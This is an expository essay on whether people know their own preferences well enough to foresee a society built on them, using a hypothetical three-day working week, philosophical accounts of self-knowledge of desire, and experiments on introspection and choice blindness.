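# Whether people know their own preferences well enough to foresee a world shaped by them

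## The steps from a preference to a foreseen world

Most people can say what they want, but they find it harder to say what the world would be like if they got it, and whether they would like living there. Several fields study parts of this question. Philosophers ask how people come to know their own minds and what would be good for them. Psychologists test how steady people's choices are and how well they predict their own feelings. Economists and decision theorists (who study how choices should fit beliefs and wants) work out what follows when many people act on their preferences.

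Suppose Mara works five days a week in an office, wants a three-day working week for everyone, and would vote for it. Does she want the three-day week itself, or something it would give her, such as more time with her children or less time with her manager? If she only wants less time with her manager, a new manager would be enough. Is her preference settled, or would she have answered differently if the question had mentioned pay? Would she enjoy the extra days off? Would she still want them after ten years, when they had changed her habits and perhaps her concerns? If three days are better than five, would zero be better still? Who would staff the hospitals if everyone worked three days a week?

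Mara can get any one of these steps right and the others wrong. She might know that she wants free time but be wrong about how she would feel with four free days a week. She might be right about her feelings but not know what would happen to the hospitals, because she can't learn how many nurses the country has by introspection.

### Preferences, values and utility functions

A preference is one person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), it differs from a belief because it evaluates something, and from a judgment that something is good because it compares two things. For example, Mara prefers a three-day work week for everyone to the present five-day one.

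Even that sentence leaves much open. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks, to take the encyclopedia's example, depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. On this view, she ranks what the goods will bring her. Mara's preference for a "three-day week" likewise depends on what it would bring her, and the phrase leaves out the pay. She may prefer three days on full pay to five days, and five days to three days on 60% of the pay, without inconsistency, because the two three-day weeks are different options.

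A value is a lasting concern, such as freedom or friendship, that a person endorses and that explains many of her preferences. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance. If the value behind Mara's wish is freedom to direct her own time, it should show up elsewhere in her life, perhaps in the promotion she turned down or her dislike of package holidays.

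Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions. They become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value but work against another. Mara may therefore not notice how much she cares about security until someone asks her about the hospitals. Schwartz also observes that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, never in a single act. In her private life, Mara can act freely on Saturday and prudently on Monday. But a law that fixes the working week for everyone is a single act, so she has to balance those values once, within that law.

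A utility function gives each outcome a number so that Mara prefers outcome A to outcome B exactly when A's number is higher, written u(A) > u(B). Suppose she ranks the three-day week above the four-day week and the four-day week above the five-day week. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. Such a function exists only if her preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C).

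Decision theorists use gambles to measure how strongly Mara prefers one outcome to another. They assign the utilities u(three days) = 1 and u(five days) = 0, then offer her a choice between a certain four-day week and a lottery that yields three days with probability p and five days otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, then u(four days) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. These numbers now show how far apart the outcomes are in her preferences, as well as their order.

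Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that several utility functions can fit the same observed choices. Expected utility theory does not by itself establish what anyone wants. The function is a compact record of rankings Mara already has, so nobody can use it to find out how she would rank the zero-day week if she has never ranked it.

Researchers learn about preferences in two ways. A stated preference is what a person says she prefers, as when Mara tells a pollster that she wants the three-day week. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply. In the simplest version, if she chooses X when she could have had Y, she reveals that X is at least as good for her as Y. Suppose Mara's employer offered her three days a week at 60% pay last year, and she stayed on five.

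Mara may mean what she tells the pollster, even though her own choice seems to contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two general reasons why choices can fail to reveal preferences. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and Mara may have stayed on five days because she believed that part-timers lose their jobs first. People also have preferences about things that nobody can offer them, such as which lottery ticket wins or how Paradise is arranged, and no employer can offer Mara a three-day week *for everyone*.

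Choices can also depend on what other options are available. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who leaves an apple if it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl but takes it if there is also an orange. She likes apples equally well in both cases. Mara may likewise refuse to be the only person in her office working three days a week, but be glad to do so if her colleagues do too.

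### Wanting it, liking it, judging it good

In ordinary speech, people conflate three attitudes that Mara might have towards her three-day week. She might want it, meaning that she tends to act to bring it about. She might like it when it comes. She might judge it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She gets up to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant and thinks that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers have built rival theories of desire on each of these attitudes. On action-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in the thing seeming to be so. On good-based theories, it is to believe the thing good or for it to appear good to you.

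Each theory has trouble with cases where the attitudes occur separately. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. He does not want to double-fault, so a disposition to act seems not to be enough for desire. Stampe also held that a person can consistently believe a thing is good without it seeming good to her, and so without wanting it. Mara's brother might be persuaded by every argument for the three-day week and still not want it.

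The gap between wanting and liking matters most for foreseeing a world, since people act on what they want and then live with how it feels. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a choice, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. They note that people make systematic errors when they look back on past episodes, and that these errors can lead them to prefer a plainly worse option. If Mara bases her wish on a fond memory of one long summer off, she is relying on how she remembers feeling, which may differ from how she felt at the time.

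The separation between wanting and liking also has a basis in the brain. According to *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), an article in *American Psychologist*, large and robust systems that involve dopamine generate the pull towards a reward, while smaller and more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine produce the pleasure of having it. In addiction, the pull can grow without the pleasure growing. This is evidence that wanting and liking can diverge, though not that they do so in Mara's case, because a considered wish for a new labour law is very different from a craving triggered by a cue.

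France offers a closer comparison, because many French employees moved to a 35-hour week. More than half of them told French labour ministry researchers that it had improved their lives, according to *35-hour week has increased the quality of life in France*, an article in the trade magazine Personnel Today. The article also cites polling in which 63% felt more stressed at work and 67% said they had too much to do in too little time. The figures are second-hand and may not describe the same people, but they are consistent with a shorter week that made time at home better and time at work worse. When Mara imagines her three-day week, she is probably thinking mostly of the four days off.

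### Two worlds shaped by preferences

"A world shaped by preferences" can mean the world a person would pick from complete descriptions of possible worlds, or the world that results when people act on what they want. The hospitals in the world Mara would pick have enough nurses, because she would reject any description in which they did not. If people actually worked a three-day week, the number of nurses would depend on how many people wanted to nurse, how long their training took and what else they could do with their time.

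The introduction of the 35-hour week in French public hospitals is an example of this difference. *35-hour week negotiations in public hospitals* (2001), a report from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, says that all 780,000 employees were to change to the 35-hour week from January 2002. The government promised 40,000 new posts, later raised to 45,000. The original 40,000 would have increased staff by 5.3%, while one union estimated that working time would fall by 10%. Training a nurse takes three years, and the students who were to fill the posts had not begun their courses. The hospitals already lacked 15,000 to 20,000 nurses, and an appeal to retired and foreign nurses would bring in at most 2,000 people.

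Staff kept working the missing hours, and by the end of 2007 they had accumulated 23 million hours of overtime and 3.5 million days in savings accounts for time off, according to Eurofound's *Emergency service doctors strike over excessive working hours*. They were legally required to take those days by the end of 2012, which would have meant closing hospitals for months, according to WAMC, an American public radio station. Service-Public's *Hours of Work in the Hospital Public Service (HPF)*, a French government page checked in March 2026, still gives 35 hours a week as the norm. The episode shows that for years many hospital staff mostly did not get the shorter hours the law gave them, but it does not show that the French were wrong to want them.

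Mara's proposal is much larger. Going from five days to three cuts each person's working time by 40%, so covering the same shifts takes two-thirds more people. For a hospital workforce of 780,000, that means another 520,000 people.

In Denmark the shortage harmed patients. Denmark began a parental-leave programme in 1994, according to *How Nurses Affect Health Care Delivery and Patient Health* (2017), a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research. Any parent could take up to a year off for each child aged eight or under. Many nurses did, and Friedrich and Hackmann used employment and patient records to trace the effects in *The Returns to Nursing* (2021). Employers could not replace the nurses on balance, although the government expanded training and immigration. Nurse employment fell by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes. Friedrich and Hackmann estimate a large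 increase in nursing-home deaths and in readmissions of heart-attack patients within 30 days, but they find no evidence of more deaths in hospitals.

No one in this story seems to have wanted the wrong thing. A nurse who took a year off with a small child may have known exactly what she wanted, liked the year as much as she expected and judged it good afterwards. But she could not have learned how many other nurses were about to do the same by examining her own preferences.

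### Three ways in which a value may or may not scale

A value scales if the person who holds it still endorses the result when it is fulfilled to a much greater degree, when everyone acts on it, or after she has lived with it for a long time. These tests are separate, so a value can pass one and fail another. The Danish nurses' wish for time with their children caused problems when many of them acted on it, but nothing in the evidence suggests that any single nurse had too much time with her children.

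For Mara, the test of amount is the zero-day week. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues studied how little paid work is enough to bring the mental health benefits that usually come with a job. They used answers that 84,993 people in the United Kingdom gave between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health at different working hours. When unemployed people started working eight hours a week or less, their scores on a 36-point mental health scale rose by 1.11 points for men and 0.93 for women. Among people with jobs, most groups did about as well at one to eight hours a week as at 44 to 48, and no single number of hours was best.

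On this evidence, Mara's three days look safe enough and zero days look worse, so "less work is better" would fail the test of amount somewhere below eight hours a week. But for men, the early gain in life satisfaction faded or vanished between 16 and 24 hours a week, a range that includes three eight-hour days. More seriously, Kamerāde and colleagues observed people without work in a country where most others had it. On the theories they review, part of what a job provides is routine, company and a sense of identity, which people might or might not find elsewhere if nobody had a job. The study looks at changes in one person's hours at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone's hours changed together.

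Mara may also be unable to predict how her feelings about the three-day week will change over time. It might suit her in its first year and bore her in its tenth, even if the number of days off and the number of people taking them stayed the same. Or she might come to love it for reasons she cannot now imagine.

### How well is well enough

How much self-knowledge Mara needs depends on what she is deciding. Suppose she is choosing among five films. If she knows that she prefers one of them to the rest, she does not need to rank the other four, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about everyday choices. She also does not need to know why she likes it or how much. If she is wrong, she loses an evening, or less if she walks out.

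A three-day week for a whole society is harder for her to judge, partly because she cannot be sure what will come with it. On the earlier scale, a three-day week that goes well is worth 1 to her and staying at five days is worth 0. Suppose she gives −4 to a three-day week in which the hospitals fail. If the chance of failure is q, the expected utility of the change is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4) = 1 − 5q, so she should favour it if q is below 20%. Now suppose she has misjudged herself, and living among failing hospitals would be a −9 for her. The expected utility is then 1 − 10q, and the limit drops to 10%. If the real risk is 15%, she would vote for the change on her mistaken view of herself and against it on the correct one, although her *ranking* of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

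To choose a film, she only had to rank her options. Here she also needs to know how much she prefers one outcome to another, though she has never lived through any of them, and other people will suffer with her if she is wrong. She also can't simply walk out, as she could from a film. A parliament could restore the five-day week in an afternoon, but nurses who had left the profession might not come back, and their replacements would need three years of training.

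## How people come to know what they want

Before Mara can work out how much she would like a three-day week, she has to know that she wants one. This is easy for small things. If someone offers her tea, she says at once whether she wants it, without studying her own behaviour for clues, and she is nearly always right. Philosophers disagree about how she knows this, and they disagree more about larger wishes, where people hesitate and are sometimes wrong.

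Most of these philosophers write about desires for a single thing rather than preferences between two. Alex Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* gives the example of a diner who wants to eat at a sushi bar, also wants to eat at an Indian restaurant, and prefers the Indian restaurant. So if Mara finds out that she wants a three-day week, she still has to find out whether she prefers it to a four-day week.

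### Katherine at the crib

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes a young mother, Katherine, who hears the words "have another" in her head while watching her son sleep. The words startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question, or the answer to something she has been considering for months.

Katherine could ask whether she ought to have a second child, given her work, money and family. Lawlor points out that whether she wants one is a separate question. She might want one and decide against it, or have one to please her family without wanting it. She feels that the question of what she wants already has an answer, and that she would be better off knowing it. What she should do next depends on which account of self-knowledge is right.

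### Asking oneself and weighing reasons

Perhaps a person only has to ask herself what she wants. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker holds that a rational person who wants something, and understands what wanting is, thereby knows that she wants it, without needing evidence about herself. Lawlor quotes his test question, "Shall I give you X?" A rational person who wants X will say yes, and because she has the concept of desire, she will also say yes to "Do you want X?" Lawlor grants that this is plausible for simple desires. Someone with flu, for example, just knows that she wants to be over it.

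It helps much less in Katherine's case. If someone who could arrange it asked her "Shall I give you another child?", the question would not bring her any closer to knowing whether she wants one. Lawlor argues that being rational and understanding the words would not be enough, because she could answer only by noticing what the question stirred up in her. A defender of Shoemaker can reply that Katherine has no desire yet, since she would know about it if she had one. But this doesn't fit her sense that there is something to find out.

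Byrne also has a counterexample from belief. Pam can't recall her new officemate's name, though it is on the tip of her tongue. On the train home, she remembers that it is Andy. She must have believed this all along, or there would be no explanation of why the name came back to her. If people can hold a belief without being in a position to know that they hold it, the same may be true of desires. Shoemaker also had doubts. People can list some of their beliefs by listing things that are true, but he wrote in an earlier paper that he could find no comparable formula for desires.

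On Richard Moran's account, Katherine has to make up her mind. She replaces the question "Do I want another child?" with "Is another child to be desired?", weighs the reasons, and forms or renews the desire in answering. Moran allows that she could learn of a desire another way, such as from a therapist, but he thinks she would then be estranged from it. If someone learns this way that she feels betrayed, and can neither endorse nor reject the feeling, he writes that the information "may as well be about some other person". On his account, Katherine's word on what she wants carries special weight because nobody can make up her mind for her.

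But people often fail to want what they have good reason to want. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, considers two meanings of "to be desired". If it means *good*, the method often gives the wrong answer, because someone can decide that it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran later accepted that a person can want something because it is trivial and disgusting, and still recognise the desire as her own. If "to be desired" means *attractive to her*, Katherine must know what already attracts her before she can weigh anything, so she needs another way of knowing her desires. Lawlor objects that Moran has replaced the question of what Katherine wants with the question of what to want. That seems right, since Katherine could finish listing her reasons and still wonder what she wants.

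### Looking at the thing itself

Byrne agrees with Moran that people look outward to know their own minds. Both draw on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who remarked that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the world and not about yourself. Byrne proposes a similar rule for desire: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. By "desirable" he means having qualities such as being pleasant or excellent. Asked whether he wants to go to the Indian restaurant, he thinks about the food, the décor and the short walk, none of which is a fact about his mind.

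He first tries the rule with "best" in place of "desirable", and it fails in two ways. He can want to go to the sushi bar even though it is only his second choice. He can also know that dinner with a tedious companion is the best of his bad options without wanting to go at all.

Byrne argues that the rule can give people knowledge of what they want, even though plenty of desirable things go unwanted, because people mostly want the options they *believe* to be desirable. This also explains why the rule works only in one's own case, since Katherine's opinion that a second child would be a delight is poor evidence of what her neighbour wants. But people don't always want what they believe to be desirable. In Byrne's example, he is lying miserably on the sofa and knows that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, yet he doesn't want to go, and he knows that he doesn't. He says he doesn't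 apply the rule here because he can see that he intends to stay on the sofa, and since staying there has nothing to recommend it, he would be cycling if he wanted to.

The philosopher Lauren Ashwell thinks such cases are too common for Byrne to treat as exceptions. In *Knowing Our Desires* she points out that people can judge something good without wanting it, or the reverse. She can judge exercise valuable and know that she doesn't want to do any, and she can know that she wants another drink while judging it a bad idea. If Byrne replied that the drink is desirable in the weak sense that there is something to be said for it, far too much would count as desirable. For example, burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, but she has no desire to burn them.

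Ashwell's explanation is that people pick up judgments of value from many places. A dentist can convince a patient that flossing is desirable without making it appealing. Ashwell suggests that a better guide to what people want is whether the thing *appears* desirable to them, as the extra drink does even to someone who thinks it unwise. Katherine may accept everything her relatives say about the advantages of a sibling for her son and still not find the prospect appealing.

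Webber finds a similar idea in Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people's desires show in how things appear to them. To someone who wants to get to work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get out of bed. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel sets out to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he isn't sentimental, but he can't do it. He had drawn conclusions about himself from his behaviour, and Webber argues that he should have paid attention to how the cats appealed to him.

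Ashwell does not think appearances of desirability are enough either. They seem to accompany liking, and people can like something without wanting it. Children also recognise from about the age of two and a half that different people want different things, which would be surprising if they learned of their own desires by seeing desirability as a property of the object. She concludes that we have to "keep one eye on ourselves". *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation* (Shimamura, 2021) argues that Moran, Byrne and Ashwell all fail either to explain people's authority about their own desires or to keep the method outward-looking.

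Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends a version of Byrne's rule in which a person judges the option with everything considered. The man on the sofa may think that cycling is desirable in some respects but undesirable overall, perhaps because of his apathy. Byrne had similarly replied in 2018 that the prospect of getting tired could outweigh all the attractions. Roche also suggests that some apparent desires are only urges. His example is Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit but keeps glancing at the bag where a colleague has cigarettes. If Sinclair does want one, Roche says, he can learn this from evidence such as his anxiety and his mental images of cigarettes, and so override the rule.

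The first reply is hard to test, because the main sign that the man judges cycling undesirable overall may be that he doesn't want to go. The appeal to evidence is more convincing, but accepting it is a large concession, because Byrne's rule is then most useful when people already want what they judge desirable. When they are torn, as Katherine is, they need some other method.

### Finding the words

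The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that an emotion changes when a person finds a better description of it, and that desires are bound up with emotions. Someone who feels ashamed may want her pride back, for example, and only a person who grasps shame, dignity and respect can understand that desire. On this view, Katherine partly shapes her desire by trying to say what it is. Her feeling is vague at first, and it may settle into longing for another child or sadness that her son is growing up, depending on how she comes to describe it.

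Taylor denies that people can give themselves any emotion they like by naming it. They have to "see-feel" that the description is right. Without this condition, Katherine could talk herself into anything. But if some descriptions are wrong for her, they must fail to fit something already in her, so she has to discover what she wants, at least in part. Lawlor observes that some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first description they think of and try to live by it. She argues that being able to live with a description doesn't prove that it was correct.

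### Working it out from evidence

Lawlor herself thinks Katherine has to work out what she wants from what goes on in her mind. As Katherine puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She asks why she keeps coming back to these thoughts, and infers that a desire for another child is causing them. Then she tries out this conclusion by saying to herself "I think I want another", noticing whether she resists, and perhaps keeping the baby clothes for now.

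Katherine may find that her first guess, that she wants a second child, was wrong. In one version of the story, she notices that the child she imagines is always just like the son she has. She wants to have him all over again, and a second child would not give her that. In another version, her guess is right. It explains why she has been thinking about babies so much. She begins to feel hope where she used to feel envy, and to ask how they might manage it instead of whether she wants it. Lawlor treats these changes as good signs that the guess is right, though no sign is certain.

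Quassim Cassam extends this to nearly everything people want. In *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, he mocks the idea of *homo philosophicus*, an imaginary creature who wants only what it has reason to want and could therefore work out its desires from its reasons. Real people can want a gin and tonic even after their doctors have told them to cut down. Cassam thinks they know this by inference too. They imagine the taste or remember last night's drink, notice how they respond, and infer that they want one, so quickly that they are barely aware of doing it. They sometimes realise when the drink arrives that they wanted something else.

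Cassam calls knowing that you want a gin and tonic "mundane" self-knowledge, and knowing your character, values and deepest desires "substantial" self-knowledge. He thinks the substantial kind is what people usually mean by knowing themselves, though he sees the difference as one of degree. Mara can tell in a moment that she would like this Friday off, but to know that she values freedom more than security, she has to look at how she has felt and acted over many years, including the promotion she turned down. An old friend might interpret that history better than she does.

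The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further. Roche lists him among those who hold that people know their own minds through the same mind-reading ability that they use on others. Carruthers allows, however, that this ability has direct access to a person's own sensations and mental images. Katherine's husband could therefore draw the same kind of conclusion about her as she does, but without her memory of the feel of a newborn. Experiments on what people report about their own choices can test how good such conclusions are.

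Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, objects that even a correct inference leaves out what is special about knowing one's own desire. In his example, Issa is hungry and can't think what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her she wants ice cream, because nothing else ever satisfies her when she asks that question. She believes him and goes to the freezer, but she is acting on Rudy's advice. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream and needs no evidence that she wants it. Marcus thinks she knows what she wants because she takes pleasure in imagining it, and that this pleasure is the desire. He grants that Katherine's detective work can help her, but only by leading her back to the point where the thought of another child pleases her directly. This describes cravings well, but it is less clear that it covers Katherine, who already enjoys imagining a newborn and still doesn't know whether she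 wants one.

### A world nobody has lived in

Now suppose Mara wonders whether she wants to live in a society where everyone works three days a week. She has never lived in one, and neither has anyone she could ask.

If Shoemaker is right, she asks herself "Shall I give you that?", says yes, and knows that she wants it. She doesn't need to discover or decide anything. But she is saying yes to the three-day week as she now thinks of it, and she may not have thought of the hospitals.

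For Moran, people come to know what they want by deciding. This view has the advantage that Mara must look at the world, because many of the reasons she has to weigh are facts about it, such as what people would earn and who would work the night shifts. If one of her reasons turns out to be false, she should change her mind. However, she has to rely on predictions she has already made. Deciding does not check them, and she may feel surer of them afterwards.

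On Byrne's account, Mara sometimes forms a new desire and sometimes reports an old one, in both cases by judging what is desirable. Roche extends the method from actions to states of affairs, such as a candidate's winning an election, so it can cover a whole society. But Byrne holds that people usually want what they believe to be desirable, whether or not the belief is true. Mara could therefore come to know that she wants the new society by relying on her belief that it would be relaxed and well run, even if that belief is false. Ashwell's appearances have the same limit, because what appeals to Mara is her picture of the society, which may be inaccurate.

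Taylor thinks people partly decide and partly discover what they want. Settling on the phrase "time of my own" may make Mara's wish firmer and clearer. But she learned what that phrase means in a life where an employer has most of her time. If Taylor is right that words help to shape desires, people who grew up with four free days a week might describe their time differently and want different things from it.

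Lawlor, Cassam and Carruthers hold that people discover what they want. Mara notices that she keeps picturing a garden on a Wednesday morning, and asks why. She might find, as Katherine did, that every picture comes from the one long summer she had off, and that she wants that summer back. It would help her to know this before she votes, because no labour law can give it to her. But her evidence is about what she wants now, and she can draw only on the present world when she imagines another. Some evidence also comes too late. In Cassam's example from Proust, Marcel believes that he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has left him, and he learns from his anguish that he does. Mara can't learn in this way how much the office matters to her until she has mostly lost it.

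Marcus ties self-knowledge most closely to foresight. He argues that someone who seeks a thing for pleasure and then doesn't enjoy it only *thought* she wanted it. Whether Mara wants the three-day week for its pleasures therefore depends on whether she would enjoy it, and she can't settle that now by introspection. Marcus adds that people often get this wrong because they have had too little exposure to the thing to imagine it well. If Mara got the three-day week and didn't enjoy it, many people would say that she did want it and was disappointed, a way of speaking that Marcus treats as secondary. On either description, she has to predict how she would feel.

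He limits this claim to desires that aim at one's own enjoyment. A parent who divides the bacon equally between his children knows he wants to, because he knows he has judged it fair. If Mara wants the three-day week because she thinks it fair for everyone to have time for their families, she can know today that she wants it, and she could go on wanting it even if the extra days bored her. She could still be wrong about whether the law would be fair, for example if the nurses had to keep working five days.

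## How accurately people report what drives their choices

Mara once turned down a promotion. If she did so because she values her free time, the refusal is good evidence of what she wants, and it supports her wish for a three-day week. But perhaps she disliked the man she would have reported to, and only later told herself that it was about freedom. Lawlor and Cassam think people learn much of what they want by inferring it from evidence like this, so it matters whether people are right about the reasons for their choices. Psychologists have tested this for about fifty years. They set up choices so that they can work out what influenced people, and then ask those people what influenced them.

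### Stockings on a table

The best-known case for doubting people's reports of why they chose something comes from the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment from their 1977 paper, they laid out several identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked people which pair was the best. People tended to choose a pair towards the right, and explained that its fabric was better. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

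Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly can't observe the mental process that leads to a choice. When asked why they chose something, people answer with a theory about what makes a person choose such a thing, which most people around them share. For example, they would say they chose a pair of stockings for its good fabric, not because it lay on the right. Such answers are correct when the theory happens to be correct. If people have only these theories to go on, an observer who shares Mara's should be able to explain her refusal of the promotion as well as she can.

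The stockings are an unusual case, though. The pairs were identical, so something other than their qualities had to determine which one a person chose. The experiment shows that people can miss an influence they have no reason to suspect, but it shows less about choices between things that really differ. Wilson later narrowed the claim in *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002). He still held that people have to guess at the causes of responses that arise outside their awareness. But he accepted that when conscious thinking produces a response, people know its cause in a way that others can't, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

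### Defending a choice they never made

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In a few trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People pointed out only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a critical study from the University of Tübingen. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

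Political opinions make a harder test than the faces of strangers, which few people care much about. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people on a Swedish university campus to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve statements about health care, schools and the environment. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which had been secretly moved to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a policy now appeared to oppose it. Everyone read the statements aloud and said whether they agreed, and half also explained why. They could change any answer. They corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. In a second experiment, another 232 people corrected 50%.

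Many of them kept the opinion they had accepted. When they answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second had crossed the middle of the scale. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%. Between 11% and 17% of unaltered answers crossed the middle. Initially, people who had given reasons for the false answer moved about 10 points further on a 100-point scale than people who had only read it out. This is awkward for Moran's view that people have authority about their own minds because they weigh reasons, since these people gave reasons for an answer they had not chosen.

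But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In most of these experiments, nobody had asked them to report mistakes, and complaining about a swapped photograph is close to accusing the experimenter. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* tested how often this happens. In the first experiment, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and chose which one had the higher beauty rating. In 8 of 30 trials, the computer presented the rejected picture as the chosen one. An eye tracker measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, as in the Swedish study.

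In the first experiment, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the swaps, they could pick out 83% of the ones they had not reported. With faces, they could pick out only 29%. Of the ten people in the first experiment who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of those who had reported only some swaps had at first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, whether or not they reported the swap at the time.

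The samples are small, with usable pupil measurements from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. The hardest cases are the swaps that people reported neither at the time nor afterwards. Pupils did not widen significantly in these cases in the first experiment, which had only 16 of them, from 11 people, but they did in the second. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and another research team that found the same effect in 2023 attributed it to effort. The memory test has a weakness too. Someone who remembers which photograph they liked, and which one they had to explain, can work out afterwards that the two were different, even if they didn't notice at the time.

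In computer experiments, much of the apparent blindness seems to come from people noticing the swap but not saying so. This is less certain for the conjuring trick, where people reported far fewer swaps and had no computer to blame. It also doesn't fit the political answers well, because a person who noticed the change and politely went along with it would have little reason to repeat the false answer on paper a week later. Even people who did notice could defend the wrong picture. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. So a ready and convincing reason is weak evidence of what drove the choice.

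People who accept a swap may still prefer the face they chose and wrongly report that they prefer the other one. Or they may believe they chose the other face, come to prefer it because of that belief, and report their new preference correctly. The philosopher Dominic Lopes interprets the face experiment in the second way. On his view, people know what they prefer now but don't know that their preference has changed, or why. The results of Strandberg and colleagues support this for political opinions, since a mistake about one's own view would be unlikely to last a week.

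Suppose a pollster misreads Mara's form and asks why she favours the five-day week, which she had not chosen, and she gives him three good reasons. If her view has changed, her answer is accurate, but it isn't a reliable guide to what she thought yesterday, or perhaps to what she will think next month.

### A hundred choices between homes

These tricks can show that people are able to justify a choice they didn't make, but not how well they explain the choices they did make. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied this with ordinary choices and no deception about the outcome. Each person made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

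To check these ratings, the researchers needed to know how much each attribute had really counted. They used a standard model in which a person gives every attribute a weight w, scores each home on it from 0 to 1, and adds up the results:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is the home's score on the first attribute, and so on. Suppose Mara gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else 0. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.2, is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her. A small home with a perfect kitchen, scoring 0.4 and 1, is worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so she takes the large one. Given 100 such choices, a computer can search for the weights that best reproduce them.

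Not everyone chooses in this way. Some people consider only one attribute. Some consider several but weight them equally. Others note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, so they probably underestimated how well people could describe their own choices.

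For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.80 in one group of about 240 people and 0.86 in a second group of similar size. It was 0.57 in a third group, who chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

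About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to remember and report. Excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82, and to 0.52 for films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

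If people only apply shared theories to their own behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, an observer who sees the same behaviour should be able to explain it equally well. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices one original participant had made, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that participant's weights. The observers were less accurate than the participants, even though the participants had not been paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. This suggests that the participants drew on something the observers didn't have.

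People may report what drives their choices more accurately than observers can because they already know their own tastes, not because they introspect. A man may know from years of flat-hunting that he hates small rooms, and he can report this without having noticed anything about his last hundred choices. The researchers think such prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person in age and background. But they acknowledge that they haven't ruled it out.

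They also asked 147 researchers who study decisions to predict the result for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average guess of 0.32. The experts were evidently more sceptical about self-knowledge than they should have been for this kind of choice.

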